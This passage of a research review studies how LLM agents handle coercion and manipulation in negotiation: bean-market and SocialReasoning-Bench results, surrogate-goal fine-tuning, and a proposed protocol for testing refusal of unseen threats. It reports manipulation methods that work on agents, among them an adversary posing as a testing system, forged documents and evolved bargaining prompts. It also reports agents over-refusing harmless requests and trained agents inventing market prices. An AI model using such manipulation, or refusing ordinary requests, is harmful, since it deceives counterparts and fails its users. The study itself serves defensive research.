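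Huang and colleagues don't break down the losses by strategy, so commitments, false claims or something else could have caused most of them. In tasks where one agent needed another's approval, Smith and colleagues found that false claims raised approval rates more than threats did. They also found that the reviewing agents never gave a threat as their reason for approving.

### Were the arguments too strange?

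Huang and colleagues suggest that the strategies worked because they lay outside the models' safety training, a problem they call a distributional gap. Models learn from text that reflects the tricks people fall for. Developers then train them on human judgements about what counts as a threat, and human testers try the attacks they can imagine. Models therefore get a lot of practice with manipulation that works on people but very little with arguments that most people would laugh at. With no learned response to such an argument, a model engages with it out of general helpfulness. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly guessed that models gave in to pointless threats because such threats rarely appear in ordinary text.

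This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. If it is right, sellers should lose more often to a strange argument than to a conventional one at the same price. Huang and colleagues say the models coped well with conventional tactics such as extreme opening prices, strategic concessions and appeals to authority, by holding their price, naming the tactic in their reasoning or making a counter-offer. But they give no loss rate for these tactics, and a general impression of firmness isn't enough when losses are so rare. Someone who read 100 of GPT-5's games against the strange strategies would have a 61% chance of seeing no losses there either.

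Outsiders also don't know what the models' training contained. Wikipedia is a common source of training text, so the models had probably seen the ideas behind the strategies, even if they hadn't seen them combined this way. It is hard to say which strategies count as strange. The invented coffee convention is an appeal to authority, and the Weeping Consumer is an emotional appeal. Huang and colleagues mention a real case in which journalists got an AI vending-machine operator to give away snacks, partly with fabricated official documents. They think a human seller would have dismissed this, but people are also fooled by forged documents.

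The differences between models need another explanation. Qwen3-4B took losses 34 times as often as GPT-5, and Huang and colleagues report no plain games for it. Some of its losses may reflect poor bargaining. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the same model as a buyer in ordinary negotiations. In one set of tasks, 62% of its opening messages revealed its budget or the most it would pay. In another negotiation, it opened with its target price of $209 for an item listed at $275 and ended up paying the full price.

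Adversaries that look for profit don't necessarily arrive at absurd arguments either. In *Profit is the Red Team* (2026), an adversary in one game repeatedly relied on urgency, talk of protocol and plausible constraints. In a negotiation over computing time, the adversary posed as part of a testing system and warned that haggling would lower the other agent's score. This false penalty for refusing could fool an agent that has learned to look for threats from the buyer but trusts anything that looks like a message from its operator.

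Huang and colleagues worry that a developer who writes defensive rules can't foresee manipulation this odd. In the bean market, the developer wouldn't need to, because a few lines of ordinary code could block every sale below $4, whatever the buyer said. No such simple check works for threats, because no fixed price separates the demands worth refusing from the rest.

### The follow-up and newer models

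Huang and colleagues promised a further release that would measure how well agents resist these attacks. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026), which came out five days later, appears to be that release. Its tasks have an agent either arrange a meeting or buy a product for its user. The score is the share of the available value that the agent secures, from 0 for the other side's favourite outcome to 1 for the user's.

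The researchers tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. All four did badly as buyers even when the seller wasn't trying to manipulate them. They nearly always made a deal, but their average scores were at or near zero. Explicit instructions to fight for the user's interests raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.12 in the marketplace and 0.21 in scheduling, but barely helped GPT-4.1.

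The team then brought in manipulative opponents, some with carefully designed strategies and some with whimsical ones. In scheduling, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused adversarial requests with any frequency. The other three models scored substantially lower when they engaged with these opponents. In the marketplace, agents refused more often, and the scores of those that engaged stayed close to their already low level.

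The marketplace scores had almost no room to fall further. A buyer scores 0 whether it pays exactly what the product is worth to its user or more. If the product is worth $100 to the user, a manipulative seller who raises the price from $100 to $150 costs the user another $50 without changing the score. The measure therefore misses the kind of loss that Huang and colleagues counted in the bean market.

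Microsoft Research gives no separate results for the designed and whimsical strategies, so the follow-up doesn't settle whether strange arguments work better. A summary page for Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* reports that agents were vulnerable to appeals to authority, social proof (the suggestion that everyone else is doing it) and loss aversion. These tactics are familiar, and the models in the bean market had supposedly learned to handle at least appeals to authority. The benchmark used different models and tasks, but its results are evidence against the idea that safety training reliably covers familiar pressure and fails only on unfamiliar pressure.

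Someone could now run the missing comparison. According to Microsoft's *Generating data*, a guide to the benchmark's software, users can apply hand-crafted or Wikipedia-based attacks to the same starting tasks with the same aim, such as pushing the agent towards a worse outcome. They would still need to match the prices and the number of attempts. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison or repeated the bean experiment with newer models.

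Newer models seem to bargain better in ordinary conditions. In Hua and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 scored 0.985 in a marketplace task adapted from the benchmark, compared with 0.727 for GPT-5.2. But GPT-4.1, which scored close to zero in the original benchmark, scored 0.804 in the adapted task. The original always used Gemini 3 Flash as the seller, and Hua and colleagues changed the setup, so a different opponent may account for much of the gap. A good bargaining score in one setup seems to be a poor guide to performance in another, even when nobody is trying to manipulate the agent.

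### Training a model to hold its ground

Two teams have trained language models to bargain harder and then tested them in new conditions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer against a single kind of seller, which ran on the same base model. The training program stopped the seller from agreeing to a price below its cost. The buyer's reward for a deal was

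(budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|.

If the buyer's budget is $50 and the seller's cost is $30, a price of $35 earns the buyer 0.75. Some products cost the seller more than the buyer's budget, so any deal would earn a negative reward, while walking away always earned 0. The buyer also lost one point whenever it proposed a price above its budget.

The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, which led to a period of deadlock, and later learned to persuade sellers to accept more moderate terms. Liu and colleagues report that it also did well against sellers stronger than those it had trained with, and against sellers instructed to be hostile. This is one of the more encouraging results on new opponents. But hostile sellers here couldn't punish the buyer for leaving, so the buyer could resist them by only comparing the price with its budget.

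Hua and colleagues changed the game as well as the opponent. They trained a separate copy of the small Qwen model on each of six kinds of negotiation, then tested every copy on all six. The table shows scores for four of them, with each copy's score on its own training task in bold.

| Training task | Online classified ads | Marketplace | Job contract | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.318 | 0.174 | 0.479 | 0.301 |
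| Online classified ads | **0.583** | 0.491 | 0.447 | 0.266 |
| Marketplace | 0.502 | **0.838** | 0.371 | 0.268 |
| Job contract | 0.328 | 0.161 | **0.594** | 0.373 |
| Scheduling | 0.167 | 0.172 | 0.311 | **0.540** |

Skill at haggling carried over between the first two tasks, which are both about a single price. It didn't help with job contracts or scheduling, and training on the marketplace made the model noticeably worse at negotiating a job. Training on scheduling roughly halved its score on the classified ads. If firmness under threats transfers the same way, practice with demands for money might not help an agent facing a demand to approve a bad report.

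Training on scheduling made the model firmer, but it also missed more meetings, even though every task had at least one time when both people were free. A copy trained only on the marketplace booked no meeting in 8% of games and accepted the worst available time in about 55%. Both outcomes count as worthless, so it got nothing of value for its user in 63% of games. After training on scheduling, the model booked no meeting in 26% of games and accepted the worst time in 9%, so it got nothing of value in only 35%. Some of the missed meetings were probably false refusals.

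The trained models also began to use tactics that others might use against them. In the classified-ads task, the share of messages with firm language such as "final offer" rose from 3% to 23%, and some buyers invented market prices to support their offers. An agent trained to bargain may therefore face many false claims and exaggerated commitments from other agents trained the same way.

Both teams rewarded only the result of the current negotiation, which works well when the worst an opponent can do is walk away. As in the prisoner's dilemma experiments, an agent trained this way would still have reason to give in to a credible threat.

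## Surrogate goals: teaching a language model to react to a new kind of threat

An agent that refuses a threat may suffer the threatened harm. To keep that harm from mattering, the owner can give the agent a surrogate goal, which is an extra goal the owner doesn't care about, in the hope that extortionists will threaten it instead of something valuable. The developer therefore has to teach the agent to take seriously a kind of threat it would otherwise ignore. Oesterheld and colleagues taught language models to do this and measured where else the models' behaviour changed.

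In the experiments, the surrogate goal is to stop an extortionist from burning his own money. Suppose an extortionist tells a business owner's agent to suspend a campaign, or he will spend $100 on negative adverts about the business. Once the agent has the surrogate goal, the extortionist can threaten to burn $100 instead, and the agent treats this threat just as seriously. The owner still loses as much as before if the agent gives in, but if the agent refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, he burns his $100 and the business is unharmed.

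In the earlier example, the target lost 4 by conceding and 6 if the threat was carried out. Suppose the agent gives in to a quarter of threats and every extortionist is committed. Its owner then loses on average 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 6 = 5.5 per ordinary threat, but only 0.25 × 4 = 1 per threat to burn money.

Caspar Oesterheld first proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's summary of its research on the topic. Tobias Baumann published the first account in 2017 and coined the term.

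### Why the extortionist has to believe it

Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of Alice, who decides to care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. She hopes that Bob, who might otherwise threaten to kill her, will threaten to make the sphere instead. But Bob chooses his threat based on what he believes Alice cares about, so if he thinks she is only pretending to care about the sphere, he will threaten her life.

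Alice also has a reason to keep the new goal secret, because anyone who learns of it can use it against her. Baumann thinks the problem may be easier to solve for AI systems, because developers could build in the surrogate goal from the start and a threatener might be able to verify it by running a faithful simulation of the agent.

The agent also has to give in to both kinds of threat equally often. With the earlier payoffs, an extortionist gains 4 when the target gives in and loses 1 when it carries out a threat. If the agent gives in to 25% of ordinary threats, each one earns a committed extortionist 0.25 on average. If the agent gives in to only 20% of threats to burn money, those threats earn nothing on average, and the extortionist goes back to ordinary threats. If it gives in to 50% of threats to burn money, they earn 1.5 each on average, and the agent attracts more extortion.

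Burning money is a convenient surrogate because the extortionist can commit the same sum to either threat. The threats may still differ in other ways, for instance if the ordinary one is illegal. Baumann writes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that one side or the other usually doesn't know exactly how attractive the different threats are.

Surrogate goals don't stop an agent from losing money to extortion, but a developer could combine them with a refusal policy. A known refuser is harmed only by committed extortionists, so if all of them switched to burning their own money, the owner would lose nothing. Baumann suggests introducing the surrogate goal first, because extortionists might want to punish an agent for committing to refusal, and the punishment would then target the surrogate goal.

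Extortionists may not go along with surrogate goals. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni discusses a broader family of changes to bargaining strategies that leave every party better off, and warns that AI systems or their overseers might lock in commitments that are incompatible with such changes. An agent trained to ignore any threat that doesn't hurt its owner would presumably have such a commitment.

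### Three endings for each scenario

Oesterheld and colleagues had GPT-4 write 101 scenarios, on topics ranging from home burglary and online fraud to trade wars and military coups. People reviewed each scenario twice and corrected most of them. Every scenario has three alternative endings. In the scenario about the fraudulent directory firm, the ordinary threat is to spread rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is for the firm to burn the same amount of its own money. The third ending is a pointless threat, like the earlier one about pineapple pizzas.

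The pointless threats are a control. If an agent gives in to a threat to burn money only because it gives in to anything that sounds like a threat, it should also give in to the pizza threats.

To test whether the models had learned to prevent money from being burned in general, the researchers also generated 1,216 situations in which nobody makes a threat. In 266 of them, somebody intends to burn banknotes, and 72% of these cases involve performance art. In the other 950, the notes might burn by accident. The agent can act to save the money or do something else. An agent that had generalized too broadly might waste its owner's resources campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes.

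In early trials, some models seemed never to give in to threats. This would have made the task trivial, because a model that refuses every threat already treats them all alike. So the researchers wrote a longer prompt that told the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore empty or silly ones. They recorded 20 answers to each threat.

### Four ways to teach the reaction

The simplest method was to prompt the model to treat a threatener burning $1,000 of its own money exactly like one spending $1,000 to harm the user, and to change nothing else about its behaviour. The prompt included labelled examples, some of them events such as floods and rockslides, which don't count as threats.

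Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on example answers in April 2024. In one version, they took the model's own answers to ordinary threats, including the reasoning, and used them as the correct answers to matching surrogate threats, which were threats to burn money. Other versions used answers from GPT-4, but the model learned better from its own. All versions also included ordinary threats, to keep the model's reactions to them unchanged, and pointless threats, for which the researchers kept only the answers that refused.

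The remaining two methods split the task into steps, each handled separately:

1. Detection. A model checks whether the text contains a coercive threat, what the threat is, whether it involves burning banknotes and whether the notes belong to the threatener.
2. Translation. If the text passes every check, a model rewrites the scenario with an ordinary threat that costs the threatener the same amount. It leaves everything else alone, including any sign that the threatener is bluffing.
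3. Response. The model answers the rewritten scenario under the usual prompt, which doesn't mention surrogate goals.

In one scenario, a bestselling author threatens to burn $500,000 unless his publisher adds $300,000 to his promotion budget. In the translated version, he threatens to leave the publisher, which would also cost him $500,000. The fourth method used the same three steps, but its translator was GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on 71 of the scenarios instead of a model prompted with worked examples.

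### How closely the reactions matched

For each scenario, the researchers compared the probability that the original model gave in to the ordinary threat with the probability that the changed model gave in to the surrogate threat. They squared the difference and averaged the squares over the scenarios. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points.

Chance alone would make the gap look much bigger than it is. If a model has a 50% chance of giving in to each threat, the rates at which it gives in across two sets of 20 answers will typically differ by about 16 percentage points. The researchers subtracted the difference they expected chance to produce, so some of their estimates were negative.

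| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Giving in to pointless threats | Typical change where there was no threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much worse than the others | Varied between models | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, more than 10 without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | Good results overall | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | Good results across models | 1 to 5 points at most, depending on the model |

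The methods ranked in the same order on matching with every language model tested. Fine-tuning and the three steps also left reactions to ordinary threats almost unchanged, while the simple prompt changed them. Fine-tuning the translator did not alter these broad conclusions.

GPT-3.5 often refused to do the translation in the three-step method, so the method produced answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. It probably refused because translating means writing out a threat, which safety training may discourage.

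The simple prompt also harmed general ability the most. With the prompt, Claude 3 Opus scored much lower on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, apparently because it refused to answer more often. GPT-4's scores on these tests didn't fall, but it refused far more often when the researchers asked whether it agreed with various statements about goals and personality. Fine-tuning and the three steps had little or no effect on scores on the standard tests.

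### Where the reaction spread

Fine-tuning gave the closest match, but it also changed behaviour in situations without threats by about 9 points. This figure comes from averaging squared changes, so the model might have changed its answer by 9 points in every situation, or by 90 points in one situation out of a hundred and not at all in the rest. The figure also doesn't show whether the model shifted towards or away from saving the money.

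The training data may explain this. They included pointless threats with refusal as the correct answer, so a model that gave in to every threat would have done badly in training. But they contained no situations without threats, so they fitted both the rule "treat threats to burn money like ordinary threats" and the rule "stop people from burning money". The model reacted correctly to pointless threats, which it had been trained on, and its behaviour changed most in situations without threats.

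But fine-tuning may not be the only cause. The researchers also gave the fine-tuned models the simple prompt when testing them on these situations, and that prompt changed behaviour by more than 5 points even without fine-tuning. The good results on pointless threats are also weak evidence of how a model generalises by itself, because the usual prompt had told it to ignore silly threats and the training had rewarded it for doing so.

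Some models also misunderstood the surrogate goal before any fine-tuning. They took "burning money" to mean wasting it and gave in to pointless threats that involved waste, so the researchers reworded the prompt to specify actual flames.

An agent trained to refuse threats could go wrong in similar ways. If its training includes pointless threats but no flood warnings, it may learn to handle pointless threats but still treat a flood warning as extortion, which would be a false refusal.

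### Which scenarios the training left out

In the main fine-tuning runs, Oesterheld and colleagues trained the model on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32, so the people, demands and stakes in the test were new. But the surrogate threat in both sets was to burn money. The close match shows that the trained reaction carried over to new situations, but not whether it would carry over to a new surrogate, such as a threat to delete the extortionist's own files.

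In a harder test, the researchers labelled each scenario by whether carrying out the ordinary threat would be immoral, for example because it involved violence or lies, or would only cost the target money. They trained the model on the 69 scenarios with immoral threats and tested it on the 32 without. A model that had learned to respond to a threat to burn money as it would to a threat of violence or slander now had to respond as it would to a threat to cancel a contract. This run came closest to testing the model on a new type of threat, though again only the ordinary threat was of a new type. In their discussion of the results, the researchers say that fine-tuned models did well in general but don't single out this run.

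The software could also make each threat subtle, obvious, calm or aggressive. A subtle threatener might say that he would hate to see something happen to a business deal and then suggest a lower price. Another setting had the threatener argue that burning money ought to matter to the target. The reported results don't use any of these settings, so they don't show whether a model trained on blunt threats would recognise veiled ones.

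### Translating an unfamiliar threat into a familiar one

The three-step method could be adapted to refusal. A developer could train an agent to refuse threats in one standard form, such as "Hand over 4 or lose 6", instead of training it on every type of threat. A separate model would look for threats of any type and translate them into that form. The agent would then respond only to threats in the form it had practised on.

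Detection is the hard part. Suppose the agent refuses 98% of threats in the standard form, the detector catches 80% of threats of some new type, and the translator correctly translates 95% of those. The agent then refuses about 74% of the new threats in this way (0.80 × 0.95 × 0.98). When the detector misses a threat, the agent receives it unchanged and responds as it would have without the detector and translator. An extortionist who can practise against the system would also look for wording that the detector misses.

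Oesterheld and colleagues' detector had to find threats to burn banknotes, which is much easier than detecting threats in general because ordinary business proposals rarely mention burning money. Baumann thinks it is quite difficult to distinguish threats from trade that benefits both sides, and suggests that learning to detect threats reliably may be a critical problem in its own right. The detector first checks whether the text contains a coercive threat at all. A refusal system would need the same check, but the researchers report no separate results for it.

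False alarms could be worse than with an ordinary agent. If the detector misclassifies a flood warning as extortion, the translator rewrites it as a plain threat. The agent then cannot notice the mistake, because the rewritten text no longer mentions a flood. The detection prompt excludes natural hazards, but a genuine complaint from a customer or a warning from a colleague would be harder to exclude.

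The translator also has to preserve whatever determines the right answer, so the instruction to leave stakes and credibility unchanged is essential. An agent may be right to refuse a threat of 6 and concede to a threat of 40, and a translator that reduced both to the same standard sentence would cause mistakes. The method can't help with an extortionist who punishes silently, because there is no message to translate.

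### A standard that includes giving in

The experiments measured how closely a model's reactions to two kinds of threat matched, so a model that gave in to both could score perfectly. The usual prompt made it almost certain that the model would sometimes give in, because it instructed the model to maximise expected utility for the user and always concede when ignoring a likely threat would have overwhelmingly bad consequences. One of the prompt's examples was a hacker who demands $10,000 and threatens to publish a company's customer data.

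Conceding may often be right in such cases. In a sample scenario the researchers gave GPT-4 to imitate, an airline wants an airport to cut its landing fees by $30,000 and threatens to cancel a route, which would cost the airport $6.5 million. By the earlier rule, refusing is the better policy only if fewer than about 1 in 200 such airlines would carry out the threat. However, each concession could also encourage other airlines to make demands.

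Some examples in the prompt also blur the line between threats and hard bargaining. In one, a competitor says he will open a store nearby unless he gets a discount. In another, an employee says she will join a rival unless she gets a raise. Both might want to do these things anyway, in which case they aren't making threats in the strict sense. A developer who reused these examples to train refusal would teach the agent to reject ordinary business pressure.

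The models are also old, and the fine-tuning used only GPT-3.5. Newer models may distinguish threats from similar situations more reliably. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 to copy example answers, whereas an agent that plays against simulated extortionists learns from rewards. Each scenario was a single decision, so no extortionist could give up after a refusal, return with a bigger demand or search for a threat that worked.

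The models that never gave in during the early trials might have been more informative about refusal. Oesterheld and colleagues don't say which models these were or whether they also rejected warnings and fair offers. They say it is unclear whether never giving in is reasonable.

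## How to test whether refusal carries over to unseen threats

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent to refuse simulated extortionists and then tested it on types of threat left out of training. In the nearest study, Smith and colleagues measured how existing language models respond to coercion, but did not train them to refuse it. They know of no earlier work specifically on coercion between AI agents. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) concludes that strategies can learn to recognise extortion through reinforcement learning, but only in the form that extortion takes in that game.

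The missing experiment would have five steps:

1. Train several agents separately, each with its own random seed and its own population of extortionists.
2. Repeat the training with one whole threat type missing, then with a different one missing, until each type has been the missing one.
3. Pair every agent with every population of extortionists, as in a Hanabi cross-play matrix.
4. Add controls: warnings, ordinary offers and fair demands, which the agent should accept, and pointless threats, which it should ignore.
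5. Freeze each agent and train a new extortionist against it.

### Leaving out one type at a time

Suppose researchers choose four types of threat: stated threats, implied threats, threats to harm a third party, and penalties that arrive as system alerts. They train one group of agents on all four types and four other groups on three types each, leaving out a different type for each group. The agents trained without implied threats, for example, first meet them in the test.

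The agents that met all four types in training are the comparison group. If they refuse 93% of implied threats and the agents that never met any refuse 40%, leaving implied threats out of training caused the gap. But if the comparison group refuses only 45%, implied threats are hard for these agents even after training on them, and the 40% is weak evidence about whether refusal carries over. The researchers also need each agent's refusal rate before training, because a language model may already refuse some implied threats.

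Expected payoffs should stay the same across types of threat, or the right answer changes with the type. For example, a test of uncertain harm could replace a certain loss of 6 with a 50% chance of losing 12.

Even if researchers leave a type of threat out of training, extortionists that learn during training may discover it themselves, for instance by switching to hints once the agent refuses open threats. Researchers would have to search the training records for such threats and discard the affected runs. With a language model, "unseen" can only mean absent from the refusal training, since the model has presumably read about every familiar kind of threat. A small network trained from scratch avoids this problem but can't understand a veiled threat in ordinary language.

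### Strangers and controls

Pairing each of ten agents with each of their ten training populations gives 100 combinations, and in 90 of them the agent meets partners it did not train with. If an agent refuses less often when these partners make familiar types of threat, it probably relied on a convention it shared with its training partners.

This step also provides the right baseline for the threat type left out of training. The extortionists who use that type are also unfamiliar to the agent, so researchers should compare them with other unfamiliar extortionists. Otherwise, they might blame the new type for a failure that any unfamiliar extortionist would have caused.

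The controls should match the threats in everything, including the numbers, except what makes them threats. The earlier flood warning, for example, had the same request for 4 and the same loss of 6. Pointless threats, like those in the surrogate-goal experiments, test whether the agent gives in to threatening language alone.

### A new extortionist for each agent

Weis and colleagues argue that training against varied opponents can itself leave an agent open to extortion. In Go, new attackers beat every defence. A test therefore needs extortionists that can practise against the agent after its training is finished.

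*Profit is the Red Team* describes a way to do this with language models that doesn't need a list of known attacks. The search starts with a few sets of instructions for the adversary and uses only the adversary's profit as feedback. A program writes several variants of each set, plays them all against the frozen target, keeps the variants that earn the most and repeats the process.

In one of its games, two players bargain over how to split 100, and each has private costs of 30. An equal split gives each a profit of 20, and both get 0 if they don't agree. Before the search, the adversary earned between 20 and 22 on average from each of six models, so the models seemed able to hold out for a fair share. After the search, it earned 65 from GPT-OSS-120B and 39 from GPT-5.2. To earn 65, it had to take 95 of the 100, which left the target with a loss of 25, when walking away would have left it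 with 0.

These averages come from only 20 games per model, and the adversary could offer a bad deal but couldn't punish the target for rejecting it. To adapt the method to threats, researchers could run the search twice with each agent, first with only familiar threat types and then with the missing type also allowed. They should also give the search the same number of attempts against every agent, because a longer search finds more weaknesses.

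### What counts as a right answer

Researchers should decide which responses count as correct before they see any results. The simplest standard is to refuse every threat, but then an extortionist committed to following through inflicts the full harm every time. Another standard lets the agent concede occasionally, but too rarely for threats to be profitable.

In the earlier example, if the agent concedes with probability *q*, an extortionist that punishes every refusal earns 5*q* − 1 on average, so it breaks even when the agent concedes one time in five. The agent should therefore concede no more often than that, and slightly less often to make threats unprofitable. For a demand *d* and a punishment cost *k*, the limit is *k*/(*d* + *k*).

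With these payoffs, the agent gains little from conceding, because its average loss to a committed extortionist only falls from 6 to 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.6. The gain is larger when the extortionist loses more by carrying out the threat. If the extortionist lost 12, the agent could concede up to three times in four and would then suffer the harm only once in four.

The limit is lower if some extortionists are bluffing. An extortionist that never carries out its threats loses nothing when the agent refuses, so it profits if the agent ever concedes. If extortionists carry out only half of the threats the agent refuses, the limit drops from 1/5 to 1/9.

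If an extortionist makes the same demand five times before punishing, and the agent makes a new random choice each time, the agent concedes at some point in 67% of encounters and the extortionist earns about 2.4 on average. To prevent this, the agent has to choose once and stick to that choice for the whole encounter.

The same rule works in an ultimatum game over how to split $10. If the responder considers $5 fair, it could reject everything below $5. This gives the proposer no reason to offer less, but the responder gets nothing whenever somebody does. It could instead accept unfair offers just often enough that the proposer earns slightly less than $5 on average:

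| Offer | Proposer keeps | Responder accepts slightly less than | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | Always accepts | $5.00 |
| $4 | $6 | 5/6 of the time | About $3.33 |
| $1 | $9 | 5/9 of the time | About $0.56 |

This also fails if the proposer can try again. A proposer who offers $1 first, and $5 if the responder rejects that, earns about $7.20 on average.

### If the extortionist is committed

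A committed extortionist threatens regardless of the agent's policy, so the rule doesn't deter it. The agent loses 5.6 per encounter, compared with 4 if it conceded every time.

When an extortionist can't back down, somebody usually chose to make it that way. If agents conceded more often to such extortionists, people would have a reason to build them. An agent that concedes at the same low rate to everybody removes that reason. This won't change the extortionist it is facing, but the extortionist's owner may not build another one.

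This reply works only if the people who build extortionists take into account how agents respond. A builder may have released the extortionist before the agent existed, or may expect agents to give in eventually. The builder can also reverse the agent's argument, because agents have a reason to concede if extortionists always punish refusal. The arithmetic alone doesn't determine which side will hold out. With these payoffs, conceding is still the better policy if more than two-thirds of extortionists will remain committed whatever the agents do.

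The right answer depends on whether the extortionists respond to the agent's policy. Researchers should specify in advance what share of extortionists are committed and whether that share can change. Otherwise, they can't tell an agent that has failed to recognise a threat from one that has sensibly decided to pay.

### Reading the results

Here are invented results for agents trained without implied threats. Suppose that committed extortionists are rare enough that refusing is the better policy, and that the extortionists in the test punish every refusal.

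| Test (invented results) | Agent refuses | Extortionist's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Threats from training extortionists | 95% | −0.75 |
| New extortionists, familiar types | 90% | −0.50 |
| New extortionists, held-out type | 40% | +2.00 |
| Warnings, ordinary offers and fair demands | 35% | – |

The agent does almost as well with new extortionists as with its training partners, so it probably doesn't depend much on a private convention. It concedes to 10% of the new extortionists' familiar threats, which is within the 20% limit. But it concedes to 60% of implied threats, so extortionists have good reason to switch to them.

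The 40% refusal rate for implied threats overstates what the agent has learned, because the agent also refuses 35% of harmless requests. With a difference of only 5 percentage points, the agent may hardly recognise implied threats and may just refuse many requests of any kind. A researcher who left out the harmless requests would probably conclude that refusal had partly carried over.

Other invented results would suggest different explanations:

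| Training extortionists | New extortionists, familiar types | Held-out type | False refusals | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 5% | The agent recognises threats in general |
| 95% | 45% | 40% | 5% | It relies on a convention with its training partners |
| 98% | 97% | 97% | 94% | It refuses nearly every demand |

An agent with the results in the top row could still fail the final step. If a newly trained extortionist got the agent to concede 70% of the time, its refusal would have carried over to an unfamiliar type of threat but not to an opponent that could search for weaknesses.

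### Why the number of training runs matters

Suppose the 40% comes from ten agents that each faced 1,000 implied threats. The 10,000 results are not independent, because all 1,000 answers from one agent depend on what that agent happened to learn in training. If researchers treat them as independent, they will get a margin of error of about 1 percentage point, which is too small.

Four of the agents might refuse 85% of implied threats while the other six refuse 10%. The average is 40%, although no agent refuses at close to that rate. With each agent counted as one result, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 12% to 68%. More test encounters would barely narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes from differences between training runs.

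Researchers could easily miss this split if they do only a few runs. If 40% of runs produce an agent that refuses implied threats reliably, three runs will all turn out the same way 28% of the time. Researchers might then conclude that the method always works or always fails.

Wolski and colleagues found a similar pattern in their tests of cooperative agents. Scores tended to fall into separate clusters, and in one implementation three of the eight runs produced noticeably weaker agents. Those three runs take part in 18 of the 28 possible pairings, so they affect many scores that look independent. To calculate margins of error, Wolski and colleagues used each run in only one pairing per implementation. Likewise, the 100 pairings of ten agents with ten extortionist populations aren't 100 independent results.

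The number of threat types left out of training is also a sample size. Five groups of ten agents require 50 training runs but leave out only four types. If refusal carries over to three of those four, that is weak evidence about whether it will carry over to a fifth.

### Rational policy gradient

Two recent training methods might help agents deal with unfamiliar opponents. Neither was tested on threats when it was introduced, and nobody appears to have published such a test since.

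Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, wanted to train agents against adversaries in games where both players can gain. An adversary that earns reward only by hurting the agent can ruin the game for both. In a threat game, this adversary would carry out its threat whether or not the agent gave in, so the agent would learn nothing about when to refuse.

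Their solution is to allow only adversaries whose behaviour would be a best response to at least one possible partner. In the earlier threat example, this excludes an extortionist that punishes the target whatever the target does, because it loses 1 by punishing and gains nothing. An extortionist committed to punishing refusal is still allowed, because if the target always concedes, the extortionist never has to punish and so loses nothing.

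The method enforces this rule with an extra agent called a manipulator. One version works as follows:

1. The adversary plays with the manipulator and learns to maximise its own reward.
2. The program calculates how the adversary will learn, then adjusts the manipulator so that what the adversary learns will hurt the agent in training as much as possible.
3. The agent trains against the adversary and learns to maximise its own reward.
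4. After training, the program discards the manipulator.

To test agents with unfamiliar partners, Lauffer and colleagues used a version of their method that trains pairs of agents to find incompatible ways of playing well. In one Overcooked kitchen, a player has to pass ingredients to its partner. Two groups of self-play agents, encouraged to different degrees to act randomly, couldn't work together at all. Agents trained with the new method played nearly perfectly with any partner when they received the ingredients. In two more complicated kitchens, they also scored much higher with agents from other training runs than self-play agents did.

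The researchers then trained attackers against frozen agents in a game where two players earn rewards by collecting coins of the same colour. The players couldn't see each other's positions. One attack tried to lower the agent's score. The other looked for behaviour that the agent handled badly but another agent handled well. These were the agents' average scores:

| Training method | In training | Attack that lowers the score | Attack that another agent handles well |
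|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Pairs with incompatible strategies | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Adversary that lowers the score | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Adversary that another agent handles well | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The version that did well with unfamiliar players in the kitchen game was almost as weak against the second attack as the agent trained by self-play. The games were different, but this is a good reason to test agents with both unfamiliar players and newly trained extortionists. The agent that best resisted the second attack had trained against an adversary with a very similar goal, so its score doesn't show how it would handle a new kind of attack.

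The method can also expose conventions an agent relies on. In another kitchen, a self-play agent scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with an attacker. Its strategy depended on both players moving clockwise around each other, but the attacker moved counterclockwise. Rational policy gradient could produce extortionists for training and for the final step of the test. But it can only search among the actions the game allows, so it couldn't find veiled threats in a game without messages.

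### Strategic risk aversion

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, prepare each agent for a partner that behaves worse than expected. An adversary takes the partner's place and tries to lower the agent's reward, but pays a penalty for behaving differently from the real partner. The agent chooses its policy to maximise

the lowest possible value of: expected reward + (1/τ) × (adversary's distance from the real partner).

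The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Diplodocus used to keep its play close to human play. A higher τ reduces the adversary's penalty for departures, so the agent prepares for worse behaviour.

Qu and colleagues mainly wanted to stop agents from leaving all the work to their partners. In a simple kitchen game with a penalty for every movement, ordinary training always produced one agent that worked and one that avoided moving. Two idle agents from different runs achieved little when paired. When trained with strategic risk aversion, both agents worked, and their scores held up with partners from other runs.

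In a game of tag, two chasers trained against one runner and then faced a runner they had never met. Chasers with ordinary training did much worse against the new runner. Chasers trained to be risk-averse scored slightly lower in training, but their scores barely dropped when the partner or the runner changed. This is some evidence that risk-averse training helps with unfamiliar opponents, though the new runner had the same goal as the old one, so the test did not cover a new type of opponent.

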